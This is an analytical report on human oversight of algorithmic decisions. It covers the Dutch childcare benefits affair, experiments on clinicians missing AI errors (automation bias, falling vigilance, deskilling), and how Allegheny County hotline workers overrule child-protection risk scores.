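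The model was also vulnerable to the feedback problem. If officials had classed a mother's application as incorrect because she was €200 short, it could serve as an example of an incorrect application, and the model would then flag more parents like her. The data have since become scarcer. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the office halted intensive supervision in 2020 because of the affair and began to restart it in phases in 2025. The government says it can't estimate how much benefit money it loses to fraud and error.

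Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted that the law required all-or-nothing recovery. A mother who argued that recovering €10,000 was out of proportion to €200 would lose. A low reversal rate would have hidden the problem here because the judges applied the same rule as the officials, whereas in Medicare Advantage a high rate can exaggerate how many denials were wrong.

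The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The parents it harmed were already poorer than most. CBS found that 44% of them were in the lowest fifth of Dutch households by income, compared with 11% of other parents who claimed the benefit. Only 29% had been born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78% of unaffected people. These differences can't show how much the model, the group investigations and the rule each contributed.

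### Children placed in care

Between 2015 and June 2022, Dutch authorities placed 2,090 children of affected parents in care. The number alone can't establish that the tax office's demands led to these placements, because poorer families and single parents have more contact with child protection anyway. Many people nevertheless concluded that the demands were the cause.

CBS tried to separate the two. It studied just under 5,000 people whom the affair first harmed between 2012 and 2018, and looked for court-ordered child-protection measures in their households, including supervision orders as well as placements. It matched each person with a benefit recipient who was not registered as affected, using 11 characteristics that included family origin, household type, income and number of children.

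| Households with a child-protection measure | Affected parents | Matched parents | All other benefit recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year before the harm began | about 3% | about 3% | under 1% |
| At any time in the following three years | about 4% | about 4% | about 1% |

The affected families had more measures than other recipients, but they already did before the tax office harmed them, and their rate did not rise significantly afterwards. CBS found no evidence that the affair increased the number of measures, either overall or among single parents, people on low incomes or people with a migration background.

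This is good evidence against a large average effect but weaker evidence against a small one. With groups of this size and a rate of 4%, a simple comparison would usually not detect a difference of less than about 0.8 percentage points, or about 40 households. The matched group may also have included victims who had not yet been recognised. The authorities had recognised about 25,000 parents when CBS received its data in July 2022, and they have recognised another 18,000 since. Including any of these later-recognised parents in the matched group would have made any difference between victims and non-victims look smaller.

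CBS also lacked the information needed to explain individual cases. It did not know whether a parent had faced a demand for €1,500 or €50,000, or when the office collected the money. It had no access to the case files, so it could not see why a court had ordered a measure. It could not test placements in care separately from other measures. CBS says some families may have got into such difficulty because of the affair that authorities had to intervene.

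Researchers who read files reached different conclusions from those who talked to families. According to the legal news site Advocatie, the judiciary's own review found that money problems were never the only reason for a court-ordered placement and that other reasons were more prominent. The chairman of the Council for the Judiciary conceded that the review gives a limited picture. The official Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen interviewed children and parents, and its report *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) concluded that the wrongful demands had played a large part in families' problems, and therefore in the placements.

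These findings can all be true. A family may lose its home because of a debt, and the court file may then record unstable housing or a parent who isn't coping. The demand for payment would be an important cause even if it didn't appear as the only reason. But interviews with affected families can't show how many of the placements would have happened anyway. Estimating that number calls for a comparison group.

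### Compensation up to 2026

Reversing the decisions has taken far more work than making them did. The tax office's records show that it reclaimed money from a parent, but not whether it was entitled to do so, so staff have to reconstruct each file by hand. By July 2022 they had fully reviewed only about 7,500 of the 25,000 recognised cases.

The Dutch authorities finished the main assessments early in 2026. About 69,000 people had come forward, and the authorities recognised just over 43,000 of them as affected parents, according to *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), a Dutch government statement. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average is over €40,000. Around 7,400 parents were still contesting their assessment in February.

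Parents who lost a home, a job or their health can claim for additional damage, but these claims take much longer to settle. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had applied by March and 3,300 had received compensation. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates actual losses, and clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years. The government asked those waiting to switch to one of two quicker routes that pay standard amounts.

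In June the Council of State found that decisions on actual damage had stalled completely and that penalty payments for lateness no longer made the office decide faster, so it stopped imposing them. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court has refused to do the same, because without a penalty parents have no way to enforce a ruling. That court still orders €50 a day, up to €15,000.

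The quicker routes also have queues. Four in five parents choose a route run by a foundation, where they tell their story in person, over a faster online service. The foundation settles about 300 claims a month and needs to settle at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. In the parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before the foundation takes up their claim.

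The government expects the whole operation to cost up to €11.6 billion. Multiplying the average payment after the main assessment by 43,000 parents gives only about €1.7 billion. The operation also pays for additional damage, cleared debts, legal aid, support from municipalities and the work of assessing everyone who applied, including some 26,000 people whom it did not recognise.

### The algorithm, the law and official policy

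Much of the harm in the affair did not depend on the model, though the model was discriminatory and people often cite the affair as a case of algorithmic discrimination. The wrongful demands began years before the office introduced the model in 2013. Officials chose to investigate parents in groups and to refuse repayment plans to those they labelled. All-or-nothing recovery came from a reading of the law that the courts accepted.

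The model helped determine who was investigated, while the law and official policy largely determined how much damage an investigation did. If the office had picked applications at random but kept the recovery rule, a parent who was €200 short would still have owed €10,000. Different parents would have suffered, and fewer of them would have been foreigners. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion to the defect, it would still have unlawfully and unfairly checked foreign parents more often, but a typical check would have ended in a small bill. The compensation figures don't show how many of the 43,000 parents the model selected, so its share of the harm can't be calculated from them.

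As in Robodebt, staff involvement did not prevent the harm. A Dutch official could have dismissed a high score after reading the file. But if she found a defect, policy required her to reclaim the full year's payments, so she would have needed authority over the recovery as well as the score.

The benefits system still creates debts even when nobody is accused of fraud. Accountancy Vanmorgen reports 576,000 large recoveries across all benefits in 2024, when intensive supervision was still suspended. Early in 2025, 177,000 households had owed benefit money for more than 27 months. The government plans to replace the childcare benefit with direct payments to childcare organisations, so the tax office would have no childcare benefit to reclaim from parents.

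## Why clinicians miss a machine's errors

A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion about a scan can see the scan herself and can usually reject the suggestion, whereas the Dutch officials had to apply the recovery rule. Doctors still miss many of the AI's errors. Most measurements of how often people miss such errors come from medicine, where a biopsy or a panel of experts can often establish the right answer.

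### Limited attention and rare faults

A person who is searching for one thing can look straight at another and not notice it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to spot it.

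Software that marks suspicious areas changes where people look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a 2025 study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, but spending less time on unmarked areas is a disadvantage when the software has missed a cancer there.

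Checking also takes time, and people have little reason to check carefully when a system is reliable. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to check a recommendation properly. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, she finds an error for every 40 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 200, she needs nearly seven hours to find one, even if she misses none. After a few weeks of finding no errors, most people will check faster or less often, and on most days this does no harm.

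*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed overreliance to how people divide their attention. According to Okumura's summary of the review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

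Rare faults are also harder to catch because people who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say that something is there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

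In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

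AI can't easily make cancer less rare among the scans clinicians read by removing normal ones. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of people screened in North America have breast cancer, so even if software removed half of the scans, all of them normal, the rate among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

For a practitioner who checks a machine's decisions, the rare target is the machine's error. If the supplier improves the product, errors become rarer and she will probably catch a smaller share of them. As an invented example, suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and she catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. An upgrade cuts the errors to 10, but her catch rate drops to 30%, which leaves seven. Clients are much better off, but she now corrects three decisions in 1,000 instead of 30, and a manager who assumed she still caught 60% would expect four errors to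 remain. Extending the effect from hidden objects to wrong recommendations is an inference, although a reasonable one.

### Automation bias, falling vigilance and deskilling

A doctor approves the dose that a prescribing system recommends, although it is dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. There are at least three possible explanations. She may have trusted the recommendation and either not opened the blood results or given them too little weight, which is called automation bias. She may have been checking carefully at nine in the morning but stopped by the 300th correct recommendation, which is a loss of vigilance. Or she may have been deskilled, because the software has adjusted doses for so many years that she no longer remembers which drugs are dangerous for failing kidneys.

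A doctor may miss a system's error because they trust the system too much or because they have forgotten the pharmacology. The difference matters because a reminder to check may help in the first case but won't in the second. Both causes can also occur together, since a doctor who knows less has more reason to defer to the system.

Researchers test for automation bias by giving clinicians comparable cases with and without a wrong output. If clinicians do worse with the wrong output, it caused the difference, even if they were using the software for the first time. When the problem is vigilance, clinicians catch a smaller share of errors during a long run of correct outputs, and their catch rate recovers after a break or when errors become more common. To test for deskilling, researchers have to take the software away. If deskilling has occurred, clinicians who have used the software for months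 will do worse without it than they did before they had it, and worse than similar colleagues who never used it. Most experiments with wrong advice consist of one or two short sessions, so they can detect automation bias but provide little evidence about vigilance over months and none about deskilling.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's systematic review *Automation bias* (2012) proposed counting only cases in which the clinician had the right answer, saw wrong advice and changed to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) puts the rates in that review at 6% to 11%. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely, so a clinician who would err in 20% of cases when working alone would err in about 25%. More recent experiments have often found larger effects, partly because they report accuracy on the cases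 where the advice was wrong and don't average the harm over all cases.

### Two experiments from 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 German radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

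| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the machine's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of them wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled by suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

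According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that the radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review published in 2026, adds that the AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is one.

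In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians short written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with sudden, severe breathing problems. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to suggest pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points.

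Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which shaded the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's shading often covered areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians, but their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided figure. This was about two points better than without the explanation, a difference that could easily have been chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way, so many of them may not have known what an odd patch of shading meant.

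*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of a right decision tenfold, while wrong support made decisions less accurate than those people made alone. The tenfold figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. The review also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Clinicians defer more when an output is hard to verify, and an explanation helps only if it makes verification easier.

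### Flawed advice for physicians with AI training

If ignorance were the main problem, training should help. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

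Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

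Those averages understate the effect of the errors, because the group given flawed recommendations received them in only three of six cases. If its members did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the altered ones. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians probably never read the errors.

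The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a good deal, and we can conclude at most that it was not enough.

### Citations and wrong answers

A common response to invented answers is to make the model cite its sources so that the physician can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Their system, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook, answered multiple-choice questions and showed the passages it had used. Each physician answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it and decided whether to change their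 own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The more interesting result concerns what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| Situation | Passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
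| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much readier to change their minds when a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, whether that meant correcting a wrong answer or abandoning a right one. When they saw no support, they almost always kept a right answer, but they also rejected most of CORA's good advice. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The researchers think physicians often missed this difference, even though they had been told to judge each passage separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

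The result for wrong answers rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive or unsupportive passages at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those already persuaded by the answer might have rated the passage more generously, so the change of mind could partly explain the rating. An experiment that paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory passages could settle this, and Chanda and colleagues call for one.

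The published counts can also be used to test the review formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians' first answers were right in 48 of those 92 (52%), but their final answers were right in only 31, a catch rate of 34%. In the other 44, where the physician's first answer was also wrong, no final answer was right. Where CORA was right, the physicians' share of wrong answers fell from 27% to about 10%.

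With e at 12.5%, c at 34% and f at 10%, the residual error rate is 17.4%. The physicians did much better with CORA than without it, but worse than they would have done by accepting every answer it gave. Most of the harm here came from their resistance to good advice. Similarly, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

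These results don't justify removing the physician from clinics. Exam-style questions contain everything needed for the answer, so a physician can't contribute what she would notice about a real patient. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough relevant material.

### Time pressure in a pathology test

Clinicians also have to work quickly. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Some genetic tests can give a false negative if that percentage is below a minimum, which was 25% in this study. The experts first made the estimates alone, then repeated them at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

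The AI made experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the typical estimate was off by 13.6 percentage points when experts worked alone and 11.7 with AI. With a countdown, the errors were 15.3 and 12.2 points. But an estimate can be closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38.

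The 38 errors are 7% of the 560 assessments. The researchers call this the automation bias rate, but it doesn't measure how often wrong predictions misled people, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right and images that the expert had already misjudged. Some of the 38 errors may have had little to do with the AI, because tumour percentages are hard to estimate by eye, and an expert who says 24% one week may say 26% two weeks later.

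There were 19 of these errors both with and without the countdown, but they were larger with it, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. With so few errors, that difference could be chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger. Across all the images, the weight of the AI's prediction in their final estimates was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it, while the weight of their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Under pressure, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would settle at roughly 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold if her first estimate was right.

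More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in the mammography experiment. People who felt more confident with the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is weak evidence that she has checked it.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Most of these experiments test errors of commission, in which the clinician follows a wrong suggestion. Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes.

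The test included 14 cancers that the software had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. Since the mammograms were the same and the readers had first seen them without marks, difficult cases or a lack of skill are unlikely to explain the drop.

Eye-tracking supports part of the explanation. On these cancers, readers fixed their gaze about 6% less often with AI (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), and each fixation was about 4% shorter (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). Detection fell far more than that, so readers probably saw some of the suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

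Even when the software had wrongly marked a normal mammogram, readers were more likely to clear it with AI (39%) than without (21%). This may be because each mark came with a score, and a low score reassured readers more than the mark worried them. The software displayed any area that scored 10 or more out of 100. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they worked without AI, but only two did with it.

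A supplier could set its software to mark more areas so that it missed fewer cancers. But reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none, and readers would learn to ignore the marks if the screen were full of them. The researchers want fewer missed cancers without more marks, which requires a better model, not just a lower threshold.

In a separate experiment in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The table compares accuracy with no advice, right advice and wrong advice, using the studies that allow at least part of that comparison. It omits the pathology study, which reports average errors instead of accuracy.

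| Study | Task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | Not measured | 80–82% | 20–46% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Causes of breathing failure | 73% | 76% (standard model, not always right) | 62% (biased model) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written diagnostic cases | Not measured | 85% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Skin disease questions | 71% | 90% | 34% |
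| Taib and colleagues | Finding cancers that the AI missed | 71% | Not applicable | 39% |

The 71% that physicians scored unaided in Chanda and colleagues' study covers all questions. On the questions that CORA got wrong, physicians scored 52% unaided, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18 points, not 37. Any study that doesn't measure unaided accuracy on the cases where the advice is wrong may overstate the harm in the same way, because machines tend to fail on hard cases, many of which are hard for people too.

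### Colonoscopy after the AI was switched off

All of these losses occurred while clinicians could see the AI's output. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible polyps on the video during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

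The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it reflects a real loss of ability, about one patient in 17 left with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

The study was observational, and critics proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so we don't know how the rate would have changed without it.

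The AI-assisted examinations in the later period add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a higher rate than in unaided examinations at that time but lower than in unaided examinations a few months earlier. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as trials generally show, the assisted rate should have exceeded the earlier unaided rate. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that heavier workloads or a different mix of patients lowered detection in both kinds of examination.

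Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a highlighted box, and so searched less actively when the AI was off. Researchers could tell the two apart by withdrawing the AI for several weeks. A habit of waiting should fade quickly without the AI, whereas lost skill would take longer to recover and might need retraining.

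Trainees face a different risk, because someone who has always worked with AI may never develop the skill. A before-and-after study can't detect this, because there is no period without AI to compare against. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, the radiologist Paola Clauser asked for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. The mammography results give some reason for this, because the inexperienced readers looked as good as their seniors until the suggestions were wrong.

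### From short tests to daily work

None of these percentages can be applied directly to a working clinic, partly because researchers plant many errors so that a short study can measure their effect. In the main mammography test in 2023, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations were wrong for the group given flawed recommendations. At the 30% error rate, Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers would be right in about 62% of cases. If only 2% of the suggestions were wrong and nothing else changed, they would be right in about 78%.

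Tests may also exaggerate how often people accept a given error. Participants usually can't examine a patient, telephone a colleague or order another scan. They know that no one will be harmed, so they may take less care. In British breast screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, so the second may find a cancer the first missed, though this is much less likely if the software left the cancer unmarked for both. Researchers may also plant plausible errors, while some real errors are so absurd that anyone would catch them.

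Other features of a test make people more careful than they would be at work. Participants know that someone is watching, and once they have spotted a few errors they expect more. The difference can be large, as with the radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in a special session and 30% of the same cancers in ordinary work. Chanda and colleagues' participants had to rate every cited passage before they could continue, which no clinic enforces. A test also ends before people have seen months of correct outputs and stopped checking, and nobody interrupts it with a phone call about another patient.

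Evidence from routine care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians still caught a larger share of the errors than participants in most of the experiments did. But a trained clinician can check a heart tracing in under a minute, and many outputs in health and social care, such as a summary of an hour-long visit or a risk score built from hundreds of records, take far longer to verify.

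## How child-protection workers use and overrule risk scores

Child-protection hotline workers can overrule risk scores, and in the best-studied American agencies they often do. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers' decisions for more than a third of children differed from what the score alone would have produced.

### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher calls Allegheny County's hotline because a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score and has been in use since August 2016. The screener then recommends either screening the referral in, which means sending someone to investigate, or screening it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual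 abuse, so the score matters mainly for suspected neglect and similar concerns.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes two models in the tool's first version. Both used records of the family's earlier contact with child welfare, the criminal justice system, mental-health services and public benefits. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the agency screened the referral out. The other estimated the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years if the agency investigated. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score, without reasons. If a girl scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and her brother scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

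A foster-care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override it if they documented why. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with this label. Two other studies of the same tool found shares of 34% and 37%, though they cover different periods and count cases differently.

The two predicted outcomes, a new report and placement in foster care, are different from abuse or neglect, which often happens without any agency recording it. A new report may come from an angry former partner, and caseworkers told the researchers about divorced parents who kept reporting each other. Foster care depends on the agency's own decisions and sometimes follows a conflict between a teenager and a parent that involved no abuse. The county dropped the prediction of new reports in 2018 and kept the one for foster care. Caseworkers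 also complained that the score gives too little weight to the current allegation. In similar tools in Colorado, the allegation isn't an input, so the hungry child's score would be the same whatever the teacher had reported. The score also doesn't estimate whether an investigation would help.

### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

For at least its first year and a half, the Allegheny tool showed workers some wrong scores. Live database queries returned zero for facts that were on file, so the model scored some families as if part of their history had not happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared both versions with workers' decisions. The error allowed a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up by deliberately showing false scores in real cases.

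The fault allows a simple comparison. Imagine two families whose screens both showed 13. For one of them 13 was the correct score, while the other would have scored 18 if the query had found its history. A worker who relied on the screen alone would treat the two families alike, but that isn't what happened:

| Families shown a score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Accepted for services after investigation |
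|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct score was the same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that workers were right to investigate more of the families in the first row, because the social workers who visited them also found more cause for concern. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

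The workers didn't know about the fault, and they could have produced these results without suspecting one. They had heard the call, and they could open the same records in the county's data system, where the history was intact. Even a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated the family with the missing history more often. But the workers evidently did look at it, because after the tool arrived, the share of families investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score called for the mandatory label, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

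The results for the label itself are less favourable to the workers. They investigated 66% of all labelled cases and 57% of those labelled because of a wrong score. They therefore overruled 43% of the wrong labels but also up to a third of the right ones (about 33% if one label in ten was wrong, and 25% if half were). These figures resemble a catch rate and a wrongful change rate, but a "right" label means only that the model had the right inputs, so screening out the family may still have been the better decision.

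*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022; a different Cheng) examined the same fault in 14,475 referrals. It compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations. Workers were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. They were only about four points less likely to investigate when it was too high, and in that case there was no reliable difference for referrals without the mandatory label.

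Workers mostly corrected scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that workers worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. Scores that are too low may also be easier to spot. If the model has missed three earlier reports, a worker who opens the file will see them, but there may be no such obvious evidence that a score is too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would manage as well, since they had never made these decisions without a score. The later study found that each extra point in the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for newer staff and 0.8 for experienced staff, but it found no evidence that newer staff were worse at compensating for the fault.

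### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide which referrals to investigate. They used the corrected scores and assumed that the county would have investigated every referral scoring 15 or more. The county has never used the tool this way.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
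|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every threshold from 10 to 20. The fall in the gap from 11.3 points to 9 is weak evidence that the tool helped, because other policies and the mix of referrals may have changed at the same time.

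Workers disagreed with the tool in both directions. They screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the tool and screened in 13.1% against it. For white children the figures were 17.6% and about 19.5%. (The article prints 29.5% for the last figure, but its totals imply 19.5%.)

The article credits the workers with reducing the disparity, but random overrides would have reduced it too. Workers departed from the tool for about 36% of children. If a random 36% of the tool's decisions had been reversed, about 56% of Black children and 50% of white children would have been investigated. That six-point gap is smaller than the one the workers achieved, even though random reversals involve no judgement. Whether the workers' overrides were sensible depends on which families they picked.

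The researchers watched and interviewed 13 workers to find out how they decided which scores to overrule. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and visiting the family would achieve nothing. Another screened in a referral with a score of 11 because it combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and bad teeth, though she would have screened it out if it had included only one or two of these. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. Some deliberately took account of racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. Some of the explanations may be hindsight, because these conversations took place three years after the decisions in the data and the researchers showed the workers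 the figures before asking about them.

On the accuracy measure, the tool's decisions would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the workers' decisions. But the measure counts an investigation as right only if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, so a visit that solves the family's problem counts as an error. Tossing a coin would score 50%, and the workers' lower score is a reason to doubt the measure before concluding that trained workers do worse than chance. The workers also said they were trying to judge something else, such as whether there was food in the fridge that day.

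Cheng and Chouldechova offer a different explanation for part of the racial gap. At the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children. That difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fault, which had inflated white families' scores more often. In the period after the county fixed the fault, the gap was 5.5 points, but it shrank to less than one point when the researchers compared referrals with similar allegations and family characteristics. This is some evidence against direct discrimination by the screeners, although the number of allegations against a family may reflect biased reporting.

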